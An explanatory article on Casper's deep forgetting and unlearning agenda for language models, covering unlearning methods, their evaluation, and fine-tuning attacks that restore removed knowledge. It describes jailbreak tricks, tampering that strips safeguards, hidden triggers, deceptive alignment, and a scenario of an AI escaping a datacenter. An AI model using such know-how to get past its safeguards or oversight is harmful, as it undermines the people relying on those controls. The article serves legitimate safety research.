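# Stephen Casper's deep forgetting and unlearning agenda for safely scoped language models

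## What Casper's 2023 post proposes

Deep forgetting and unlearning is an AI safety research agenda that aims to build language models without the harmful capabilities their intended use does not require, so that neither a clever prompt nor a modest amount of retraining can bring those capabilities out. Stephen Casper set out the agenda in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, posted on 5 December 2023 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss AI risk. Casper was then a doctoral student at MIT and is now, according to Harvard Kennedy School, an assistant professor of public policy there. The idea has since appeared outside these forums. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for which Casper was a lead writer, lists both tamper-resistant unlearning and the filtering of training data among its priorities.

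The agenda responds to the way developers make language models. A model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units act on one another. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights using a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. This stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and gives the model a broad base of information, including harmful information. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on far less data to shape it for use. The best-known form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

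People get around a model's refusals with jailbreaks or further training. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists examples such as writing the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. Current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall it. Casper pointed to several 2023 papers in which fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, in one case with only ten examples. He concluded that the safety training had left the harmful capabilities in the models.

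### Scoping

Casper proposed that a model for high-stakes use should know only what its application requires. He did not mean that every AI system should be narrow. Many applications need broad abilities, but none needs every ability. An image generator, for example, can do nearly everything people want without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

The post calls this scoping, and consistently uses the term to mean limiting a model to the capabilities its intended use needs. It gives no one-line definition, and a commenter, TheManxLoiner, later asked for one.

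Passive scoping makes a model incapable of everything outside its intended task, either because it forgets the rest or because it never learned it. Active scoping uses a blacklist rather than a whitelist, making the model incapable of specific things that someone has named. For example, to actively scope a commercial programming model against bioterrorism, the developer collects material on dangerous pathogens and tries to remove that knowledge. To scope it passively, the developer keeps the programming knowledge and drops biology, along with poetry and most of history. Passive scoping makes the model less useful, but it doesn't require anyone to foresee the danger. Casper named protection against unforeseen dangers as one of the main reasons for scoping. A model may contain a hidden trigger for bad behavior or fail in a way no tester thought to look for, and a model that can do less will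 do less damage when that happens.

The post also classifies the capabilities a developer might want to remove. Its first version listed two kinds, facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that GPT-4's ability to write code is neither. It does not reduce to a list of facts, yet it seems removable. Casper then added skills, meaning proficiency at a procedure, and credited Kwa. The distinction matters in practice because researchers had built different tools for different kinds. Facts have a simple form (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and work on "model editing" had mostly changed facts. Work on editing activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text, had mostly targeted tendencies. Casper knew of little work on skills.

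The commenter RogerDearnaley raised a complication with unlearning tendencies. A model should stop deceiving people but still understand what deception is, so that it can notice when a user is deceiving it.

"Deep" describes the method. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards or corrects a model's outward behavior, and Casper argued that it therefore has no strong tendency to make the model forget anything underneath. A deep method acts on the model's inner workings. The post proposes seven families of methods, all of them deep except data curation:

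- Data curation (passive): train from scratch on selected text, so that the model never meets the unwanted material.
- Plastic learning (passive): take techniques that researchers built to stop networks forgetting old tasks, and reverse them.
- Compression and distillation (passive): prune a network, or train another to copy it, while preserving performance only on the wanted tasks.
- Meta-learning (active): train a model to do its own task well and to be bad at learning some other, named task.
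- Model edits and lesions (active): locate the parts of the network behind an ability, then alter or disable them.
- Latent adversarial training (either): train the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations, where ordinary adversarial training would alter only its prompts.
- Other direct interventions (either), down to weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks the weights.

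### Removing a capability, refusing a request, deleting a record

Casper uses "scoping" to mean limiting what a model can do, though other researchers have used it to mean limiting which requests a model will answer. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to make models answer requests on one topic, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and reject everything else. Fine-tuning the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to irrelevant requests worked best when the training examples covered many kinds of irrelevance. With less varied examples, Circuit Breakers worked better. This method pushes the model's internal representation of an unwanted request away from the original, which makes it a deep method by Casper's definition. But Yunis and colleagues counted rejections, and even a deep method doesn't guarantee removal, because a model can reject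 every off-topic request while its weights still hold everything it learned in pretraining.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses the effect of certain data or knowledge. This sounds closer to what Casper wanted, but it grew out of a different problem. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and deleting someone's records from a database does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. The company could retrain the model from scratch without those records, but that is very expensive. Most early unlearning research looked for a cheaper way to get the same result.

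The difference came up in the comments on Casper's post, where Bogdan Ionut Cirstea hoped that a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, would draw researchers to the agenda. Its organizers, Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), explained in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* that contestants would receive a model that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, along with a forget set, the photographs whose influence they had to erase. The organizers would judge the results partly with membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given example was in the training data. Such an attack should fail on a photograph if the model has lost every trace of it.

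The commenter aog replied that this was the wrong problem. If dangerous knowledge sits in identifiable training texts, a developer can perhaps leave those texts out before training. The harder case is knowledge that a model pieces together from many harmless texts. A model might learn how to conduct a cyberattack from computer science textbooks, or how to acquire a biological weapon from biology textbooks, leaving no specific dangerous text to remove. aog thought it unclear how much of this knowledge anyone could remove without damaging ordinary abilities, and said that most of the unlearning field was not trying to do so. Casper agreed, but thought the older work was close enough to be worth following. Cirstea still hoped that removing the explicitly dangerous texts would help, because a model might then have to reason its way to the rest in writing, where people could monitor it.

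Researchers soon published the same distinction. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey Casper co-wrote, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) separated removing the influence of data, which matters most for intellectual property, from removing model capabilities, which matters more for safety. Eleni Triantafillou, an organizer of the 2023 competition, drew the distinction most sharply with Humayun and colleagues in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), which proposed that the field stop using one word for both.

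The definitions of untraining and unlearning compare the altered model with one trained differently from the start. Let $D$ be the full training set, $S$ the forget set, and $A(D)$ the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from $D$. Untraining succeeds if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S)$, the model trained without the examples in $S$. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be the set of all examples in $D$ of the behavior or concept that $S$ illustrates. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, the model trained without any examples of that behavior or concept.

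Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a training set of shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong. So when a forget set contains only typical examples, the correct way to untrain them may be to leave the model unchanged. That is acceptable for a privacy request but does nothing to prevent bioterrorism. The difference also makes a membership inference attack a poor test of safety, since the attack can fail on every text in the forget set while the model keeps the knowledge those texts contained.

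By these definitions, Casper's active scoping is unlearning, but aog's hard case fits less well. The definition requires a well-defined set $S^{\text{full}}$ of examples to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that general capabilities can arise from many different examples with no natural set to pick. Knowledge that a model assembles from ordinary textbooks seems to be such a capability. If $S^{\text{full}}$ included all the textbooks, the reference model would have no knowledge of biology.

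### Eight criteria for success

Casper defined success by eight properties that a scoped model should have, not by comparison with a retrained model. He illustrated each property with a model that is supposed to have lost any knowledge useful for bioterrorism.

1. In ordinary use, the model fails a test of the knowledge needed to make novel pathogens.
2. In unusual use, it still fails, for instance when the tester gives the same test in a language that is rare in the training data.
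3. Under attack, it gives no instructions for making bioweapons, even in response to jailbreak prompts that have worked on other models.
4. After fine-tuning on a small amount of data, it remains safe. The data might train it to be helpful without conditions, or might cover biology with both peaceful and military uses.
5. It does not relearn in context. If a would-be bioterrorist pastes relevant research papers into the prompt, the model still cannot give real help, though Casper would probably allow it to look up or restate what the papers contain.
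6. Nobody can extract the knowledge from its internals. It would be a bad sign if a researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether a described procedure for making a weapon would work.
7. It beats simple baselines. It should be safer than an unmodified model with an instruction to pretend it knows nothing relevant, which Casper called a low bar.
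8. It has few side effects. It remains a helpful general assistant and can pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take.

The fifth criterion is the most demanding. A model that lacks certain knowledge can meet the others, but it meets the fifth only if it can't use that knowledge when somebody supplies it. A capable general assistant is good at using whatever is in its prompt, so the fifth criterion is in tension with the eighth.

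In February 2024 Casper added a link to *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a paper he had co-written that turned most of the list into experiments. Lynch and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model Llama 2 that two other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Those two researchers had measured how readily the model continued passages in a Harry Potter style, and found a drop of 77 percent. Lynch and colleagues asked it trivia questions instead, and it did slightly better than the original model on the short-answer ones. It had also lost some familiarity with English mythology, which nobody had meant to remove.

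### A score from the comments

The post called for a standard benchmark, and the commenter Gabe M proposed one, first asking whether fictional knowledge such as Pokémon might serve as the unlearning target because a fictional world has clear boundaries. Casper replied that the clear boundaries could be a drawback. He expected that unlearning that improves safety will probably involve fields like biotechnology, and said a benchmark should show whether removing knowledge of biotechnology also removes knowledge of mathematics and physics. He sketched a grid in which a model unlearns each of *n* textbooks in turn and is tested on *n* exams after each, with a separate grid for each of *k* strategies for recovering the lost knowledge.

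Gabe M simplified this into a single number, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing yields an accuracy of 0.25. The tester has the model unlearn one subject, measures its accuracy $x$ on that subject, and computes

$$\text{strength} = \min\left(\frac{x-1}{0.25-1},\ \frac{x}{0.25}\right).$$

Strength is 1 when the model is guessing and falls off on both sides. It falls below chance as well as above because a model that does worse than guessing must recognize the right answers in order to avoid them. For every other subject the tester compares accuracy before unlearning, $a$, with accuracy after, $b$:

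$$\text{retention} = \min\left(\frac{b-1}{a-1},\ \frac{b-0.25}{a-0.25}\right).$$

Retention is 1 if nothing changed and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. The score is strength multiplied by average retention. The tester repeats this with each subject as the target and averages the scores.

Suppose the model gets 0.40 on the unlearned subject, and its accuracy on one other subject falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The strength terms are 0.80 and 1.6, so strength is 0.80. The retention terms are 1.125 and 0.857, so retention is 0.857. Their product is about 0.69.

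That sounds better than it is, because the formula doesn't account for the model's initial accuracy on the unlearned subject. If that was also 0.60, a method that did nothing would have a strength of 0.53 and perfect retention, for a score of 0.53.

Two features of the proposal do suit the safety problem. The unlearning method may train only on MMLU's smaller development and validation sets, never on the test questions, so it has to remove knowledge beyond those examples. Casper also recommends, in a footnote, measuring $x$ with a probe on the model's activations, which would detect when the correct answer is still encoded there even though the model gives a wrong one.

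The score includes no test of relearning, such as fine-tuning the model to see whether the subject comes back or putting a textbook in the prompt. Casper's sketch had left room for such tests in its *k* recovery strategies, which the simplification dropped. Two methods could both score 0.69 even if one method's effect vanished after a few steps of fine-tuning and the other's survived thousands.

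## Why remove capabilities instead of training models to refuse

Casper's case for scoping has four premises. Safety-trained models still have the harmful capabilities they refuse to use. Fine-tuning, the usual method of safety training, leaves a model's inner mechanisms mostly unchanged. A model that lacks a capability is safer even in situations nobody thought to test. Finally, research on removing capabilities was important, neglected and tractable in 2023.

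### Refusal training leaves the capability in place

Casper based the first premise on that year's jailbreaks and fine-tuning results. One group had used jailbreaks to get bomb-making instructions from GPT-4, and another had undone its safety training by fine-tuning. In one study, even harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards. In one case, ten examples were enough to undo the safety training. That is far too few to teach a model chemistry, so if it gives detailed instructions afterwards, it must have known most of them already.

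*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Casper co-wrote, is the broadest test since then. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Some attacks trained the model on harmful examples, others used only harmless data, as a well-meaning developer might, and one disturbed the activations without changing the weights. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was.

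Tampering can also reduce a model's general ability. When the researchers maximized harmfulness without limit, one model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such an impaired model may comply with any request but give little useful help, so the researchers counted only results in which a model lost at most 10 percent of its MMLU-Pro score.

Even so, the worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Larger models did no better in shorter trials, where one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, in one case with latent adversarial training, a method from Casper's list. The clearest improvement came from a defense called TAR, which simulates attacks during training. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened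 model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with about 45 percent for the original.

As Hossain and colleagues point out, TamperBench tests whether a model refuses, not whether it lacks the knowledge. It shows that refusal is easy to remove, but not that a model without the knowledge would have done better, and a confident wrong answer can score well. The first premise also requires that the model have the knowledge it refuses to share.

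In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for knowledge that models hold but refuse to share. They asked three chat models questions that such models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation, and used jailbreaks to get answers. Then they gave each model a harmless sentence that only named the country or occupation, and trained a simple probe on its activations to predict the jailbroken answer. For the largest model, the correlation between predictions and answers was around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some. Correlations were considerably lower for the two smaller models. The model was representing these answers while reading a sentence that didn't ask for them, although the answers are closer to prejudice than to knowledge and wouldn't help anyone build a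 weapon.

### The thin wrapper

Casper compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around the mechanisms that pretraining had built. The term comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a study of networks small enough that the researchers could know exactly what each had learned.

In their main experiment, a network first learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly the letter *a*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead, using strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network with little earlier practice at counting *b* seems to have learned a shortcut, counting *a* and adding one. It then failed at its original task, and anyone who tested only its outputs would have concluded that it could no longer count *a*. Deleting the wrapper,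 which consisted of 5 to 15 neurons, was enough to restore that ability.

A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in six ways to stop. They then trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model pretrained without any twists. After 30 steps, the six models put twists in 44 to 88 percent of their stories, compared with 31 percent for the control.

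That comparison makes the wrapper idea look better supported than it is, because four of the six models were still writing twists in 31 to 69 percent of stories when the retraining began. The other two are a fairer test, since they started at 12 percent, the same as the control.

| Steps of retraining | Two models that had stopped writing twists | Control that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
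| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

So the capability had survived and gave these models a real head start, but the control caught up within 3,000 steps. The finding also depends on making only small adjustments to the weights during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues followed normal practice by using learning rates, which set the size of these adjustments, 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of the two rates, fine-tuning sometimes damaged the original ability.

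There is similar evidence from larger models. Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, the versions before any safety training, and applied them to the chat versions. On many questions, these probes predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models, though they often failed on political figures and invented names. Where the probes transferred, safety training had not erased the information and had barely changed how the models represented it.

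Safety behavior seems to occupy very little of a network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that traced it to 50 attention heads (components that pass information between words) in Llama models, to 5 percent of a model's neurons, and in one case to a single neuron. Manipulating that neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards.

Unlearning methods may have the same weakness as refusal training. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that these methods add a single inhibitor that suppresses all the unlearned knowledge, and that a little fine-tuning removes the inhibitor. This would explain an experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which retraining a model on some of the facts it had unlearned brought back others. If the hypothesis is right, many unlearning methods suppress knowledge without removing it.

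### Failures nobody foresaw

The third premise most favors removal over better refusals. Casper had in mind hidden triggers, misuse nobody had imagined, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Developers can't train a model to refuse in situations they haven't thought of, but a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help build a bioweapon in any of these situations.

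Active scoping gives only part of this protection, because a developer still has to foresee the harm, such as bioweapons. The developer doesn't have to foresee the particular prompt or trigger that would bring out the model's knowledge of it.

In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) described a comparison across 65 models. In 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks drew out more harmful capability than the best of five prompt-only attacks. His team also subjected models to 11 attacks and found that three underlying factors explained about 90 percent of the variation in how vulnerable the models were, which suggests that the attacks exploit some of the same mechanisms. Evaluators can therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet might achieve. If fine-tuning doesn't bring a capability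 back, new prompts probably won't either. None of the eight defenses in the study withstood all 11 attacks.

### Recognition, labels and reconstruction

A model that knows nothing about harm may fail to recognize it. The commenter MiguelDev raised this under Casper's post, comparing a model trained only on harmless text to a rabbit among predators. MiguelDev's evidence was weak. In an informal test, GPT-2 XL learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than GPT-Neo did. MiguelDev attributed this to the greater amount of harmful text in GPT-2's training data, but the two models differ in many other ways. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025), which Casper co-wrote, gives a better example of a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities and so may be unable to spot and avoid them.

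RogerDearnaley's comments on the post suggest a partial answer, which is to treat facts and skills differently. A model can do without the blueprint of an atomic bomb, and a retrieval system can supply such facts to authorized users if needed. Retrieval is hard to reconcile with Casper's fifth criterion, though, under which a scoped model should be unable to make new use of dangerous material in its prompt. Deceiving people and noticing deceit are separate skills that draw on much the same knowledge. RogerDearnaley doubted that filtering training data could weaken a model's ability to deceive without also weakening its ability to notice deceit, but thought some of the forgetting methods might.

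RogerDearnaley also thought labeling harmful text was better than removing it. In conditional pretraining, the developer tags passages as good or bad, the model learns to tell them apart, and the developer then asks it only for the good kind. RogerDearnaley cited a 2023 paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, as showing that this works better than filtering. MiguelDev replied that the paper's experiments used a model with only 124 million weights, and wanted to see the result in a model with 7 billion.

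Labeling harmful training data suits tendencies such as rudeness, where a model needs to know what to avoid. Labeling dangerous knowledge defeats the purpose, because the model still learns the material and only the label keeps it from the user. Later results on filtering fit this distinction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded from published experiments, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that filtering out whole scientific domains can protect a model durably, while filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests does not.

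The objection that a model could reconstruct a removed capability is harder to answer. Barez and colleagues argue that a capability, unlike a fact, emerges from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical may therefore work out another from the ordinary chemistry it kept, and the new route might be harder to detect. This extends aog's worry about textbooks, because the model wouldn't need to have assembled the dangerous knowledge during training. Barez and colleagues present such reconstruction as a possibility and report no experiment demonstrating it.

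Fabien Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, accepted that models can rediscover removed information and considered what is worth removing anyway. Roger thought some information is very hard to work out by thought alone, including biology, especially virology, and facts about an AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it. Given enough time, a model could probably rediscover other information, including known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies, and what a misaligned AI could do to gain power. Roger would remove this too, except from models that work on defending against these threats, provided that someone monitors the model's written reasoning, so that any rediscovery has to happen where people can see it.

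Roger worried mainly about an AI trying to take over, and less about a person misusing one. An AI that knows no biology will struggle to threaten anyone with a pathogen. Roger also considered teaching models false facts. If 90 percent of the software vulnerabilities an AI knows about are fake, and it can't tell which, an attempt to hack its way out of a datacenter will probably fail and expose the AI.

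Roger conceded that removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for forbidden purposes, because the knowledge that helps a student in a hacking competition also helps a criminal. Removal also can't stop a model from relearning what somebody puts in the prompt, or from rediscovering what was removed. More capable models are better at rediscovery, so Roger didn't expect removal to reduce the risk from radically superintelligent systems. It could help during a period when AIs are already very dangerous but can't yet work out virology for themselves. Its value against a misaligned AI depends heavily on how long that period lasts.

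### Neglected and tractable, three years on

Casper called this research "very neglected and tractable" and expected excellent work in the near future. It is no longer neglected. By 2026, dozens of defenses against tampering had been proposed, according to Hossain and colleagues.

The problem has been harder to solve than Casper hoped. In the mid-2025 talk, he said his own work on latent adversarial training had improved results but hadn't solved the problem, and he put it aside for a while. In another talk that November, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), he said that the best techniques applied after pretraining withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Papers that introduce such techniques often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of steps, but Hossain and colleagues note that the figure is several hundred at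 best when other researchers do the testing.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked about ten times better than earlier methods applied after training, according to Casper's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study he co-wrote. The 2023 post called data curation "likely a very underrated safety technique", and that judgment has held up well, but the post was too optimistic about methods applied to a finished model.

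### The turn to open-weight models

Casper's stated purpose for the research has also changed. In 2023 he wrote about advanced systems in high-stakes applications and did not single out open-weight models. By mid-2025 he argued that tamper resistance should be a central goal for both open and closed models. In the November talk he said that safer open-weight models were probably the most important application of research on safeguards.

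Casper and colleagues explain that a company running its own model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Anyone with the weights can switch off the filters that came with them, and nobody can monitor every copy, so the only safeguards left are those in the weights themselves.

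Casper found some 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that users had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In 2023, Casper gave fake pornography of real people as an example of something an image generator doesn't need to be able to make. It is one of the clearest harms of open-weight models so far.

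The aim has also become more modest. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the process sufficiently burdensome. Even perfect removal has this limit, since an attacker with enough money and data can always teach a model biology from scratch.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for this more modest aim in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. They define alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, and what these permit depends on context. An explanation that is fine in a classroom may be criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context. For example, detailed help with making a pathogen more lethal would be off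 limits regardless of who asks or why.

Their concept is broader than Casper's scoping because it also covers filters and monitors around a model. They recommend combining these with changes to the weights and control of the training data, which they consider the most robust defense for open-weight models. They argue that making dangerous knowledge harder to get at would stop most realistic attackers, who have limited resources, even if that knowledge is too entangled with everything else to remove cleanly. They also suspect, but haven't tested, that capability control accounts for most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment. If they are right, scoping will reduce performance.

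Removing capabilities helps less when a closed model already has monitors. Monitors can catch some of what removal can't prevent, such as a model piecing together a dangerous answer from harmless facts. But monitors are usually AI models themselves and make mistakes, and when they do, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge has less to reveal. Casper also thinks that if a closed model withstands fine-tuning on small amounts of data, its developer has a basis for a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release) that covers jailbreaks nobody has tried yet.

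Siddiqui and colleagues objected that the virology someone might use to make a pathogen is also essential for developing vaccines. Roger suggested that a developer with good removal techniques could make several variants of one model, each with different knowledge. A company could offer the public a variant without virology and reserve the full one for vetted laboratories. The company would still have to decide whom to trust, and Roger thought it very difficult to know whether a user's intentions are legitimate.

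## Whether unlearning after training removes knowledge or hides it

Roger's plan to make variants of one model with different knowledge depends on removing knowledge from a trained model. Many methods appear to do this, since after unlearning a model often does little better than guessing on questions about the unwanted subject. In most cases, though, a little further training brings the answers back, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

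### The main methods

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to minimize a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a general form which, without an optional third term, is

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. $L_f$ falls as the model loses the content of the forget set, $L_r$ falls as it does better on the retain set, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between these terms. The methods differ mainly in their choice of $L_f$.

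Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training makes the training text more probable, and gradient ascent makes the text of the forget set less probable. Researchers usually add ordinary training on a retain set to limit the damage, and call the combination gradient difference:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Each $L$ on the right is the model's error in predicting that text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. This loss is meant to remove knowledge by reversing the training that put it in, but it falls whenever the text to be forgotten becomes less probable, whatever the reason. A model can stop writing "1948" after "The World Health Organization was founded in" because it has lost the date, become worse at dates in general, or learned to avoid the right answer.

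Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the WMDP test. The test's four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry cost more than $200,000 to write. They cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the dangerous kind, so that the test itself gives little away. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer when the altered model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the same activations in the original model. RMU minimizes

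$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction, fixed in advance, and $c$ is a large number. On hazardous text the activations become noise, and on other text they stay as they were. (An earlier version steered toward the activations of a novice, which the researchers estimated by comparing prompts that told the model it was a novice or an expert in, say, bioterrorism.) According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the noise lowers the model's confidence in each next word, so its answers come out wrong or nonsensical.

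RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text toward noise, which might remove the knowledge because noise carries no information about virology. But the WMDP researchers found it sufficient to update only the chosen layer and the two before it, so the rest of the network keeps its original weights. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on LessWrong, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

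Circuit breaking has a similar retain term but no fixed target. It lowers the cosine similarity between the new and old activations on the forget set to zero and no further,

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \max\big(0,\, \cos(h_\theta(x),\, h_0(x))\big),$$

so that the two point in unrelated directions. One might expect a model to be unable to use knowledge it can no longer represent in the old way. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) found the effect so distinct that one can tell from the activations when a breaker has tripped. That is also a reason for doubt. To trip on bomb-making instructions and not on a chemistry lesson, the network must still be able to tell them apart.

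Casper was working on latent adversarial training when the post appeared. It splits the network at a layer, with $h_\theta$ the part before and $g_\theta$ the part after, and solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

In latent adversarial training, an adversary looks for the disturbance $\delta$ to the model's activations, no larger than $\epsilon$, that pushes the model furthest from the desired answer $y$. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives $y$ anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this method to remove hidden triggers and to resist kinds of attack absent from training, without any example of an input that caused the failure. A later variant, described in *Latent Adversarial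 Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviors. If a capability is hidden but a small disturbance can bring it back, the adversary should find it and training should then suppress it. But the adversary can make only small changes to activations, while someone who fine-tunes the model changes its weights.

Meta-learning makes fine-tuning itself the adversary. In 2023 Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed simulating a hostile fine-tuning run during training and adjusting the starting weights so that the run fails. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to large language models with TAR. They first apply some other unlearning method, and then solve

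$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after simulated fine-tuning and $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how badly the safeguard has fared.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Henderson's version maximized the attacker's error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this caused the error to rise sharply during the first few simulated steps and then fall again, so an attacker who trained for slightly longer would succeed. TAR instead trains the model so that its predictions on hazardous text are as uncertain as possible after the attack, which kept the simulated attacker from succeeding at any point in the run.

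Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, accuracy on biosecurity questions rose on average from 28 to 35 percent with TAR and from 31 to 65 percent with RMU. TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions from 67 to 55 percent. It is the only one of these methods that trains directly for durability, but only against the attacks its developers simulate.

### What happened under attack

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on one open-weight model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Casper's talk on tampering is based on this study. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing yields 25 percent, and a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of long written answers.

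| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

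Circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness. Tampering recovered 40 points from it, while prompts recovered almost nothing, so testing only with prompts would have made the knowledge seem gone. Latent adversarial training did not help RMU here. The three methods missing from the table ended at 64 to 71 percent. TAR resisted the attacks, but Che and colleagues considered this unremarkable because the model struggled to write fluently.

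For every unlearning method that kept the model useful, fine-tuning restored more than 30 points within 16 steps. For six of the eight, a single step restored more than 25 points. One step is unlikely to have taught a model that much biology, so the knowledge was probably still there.

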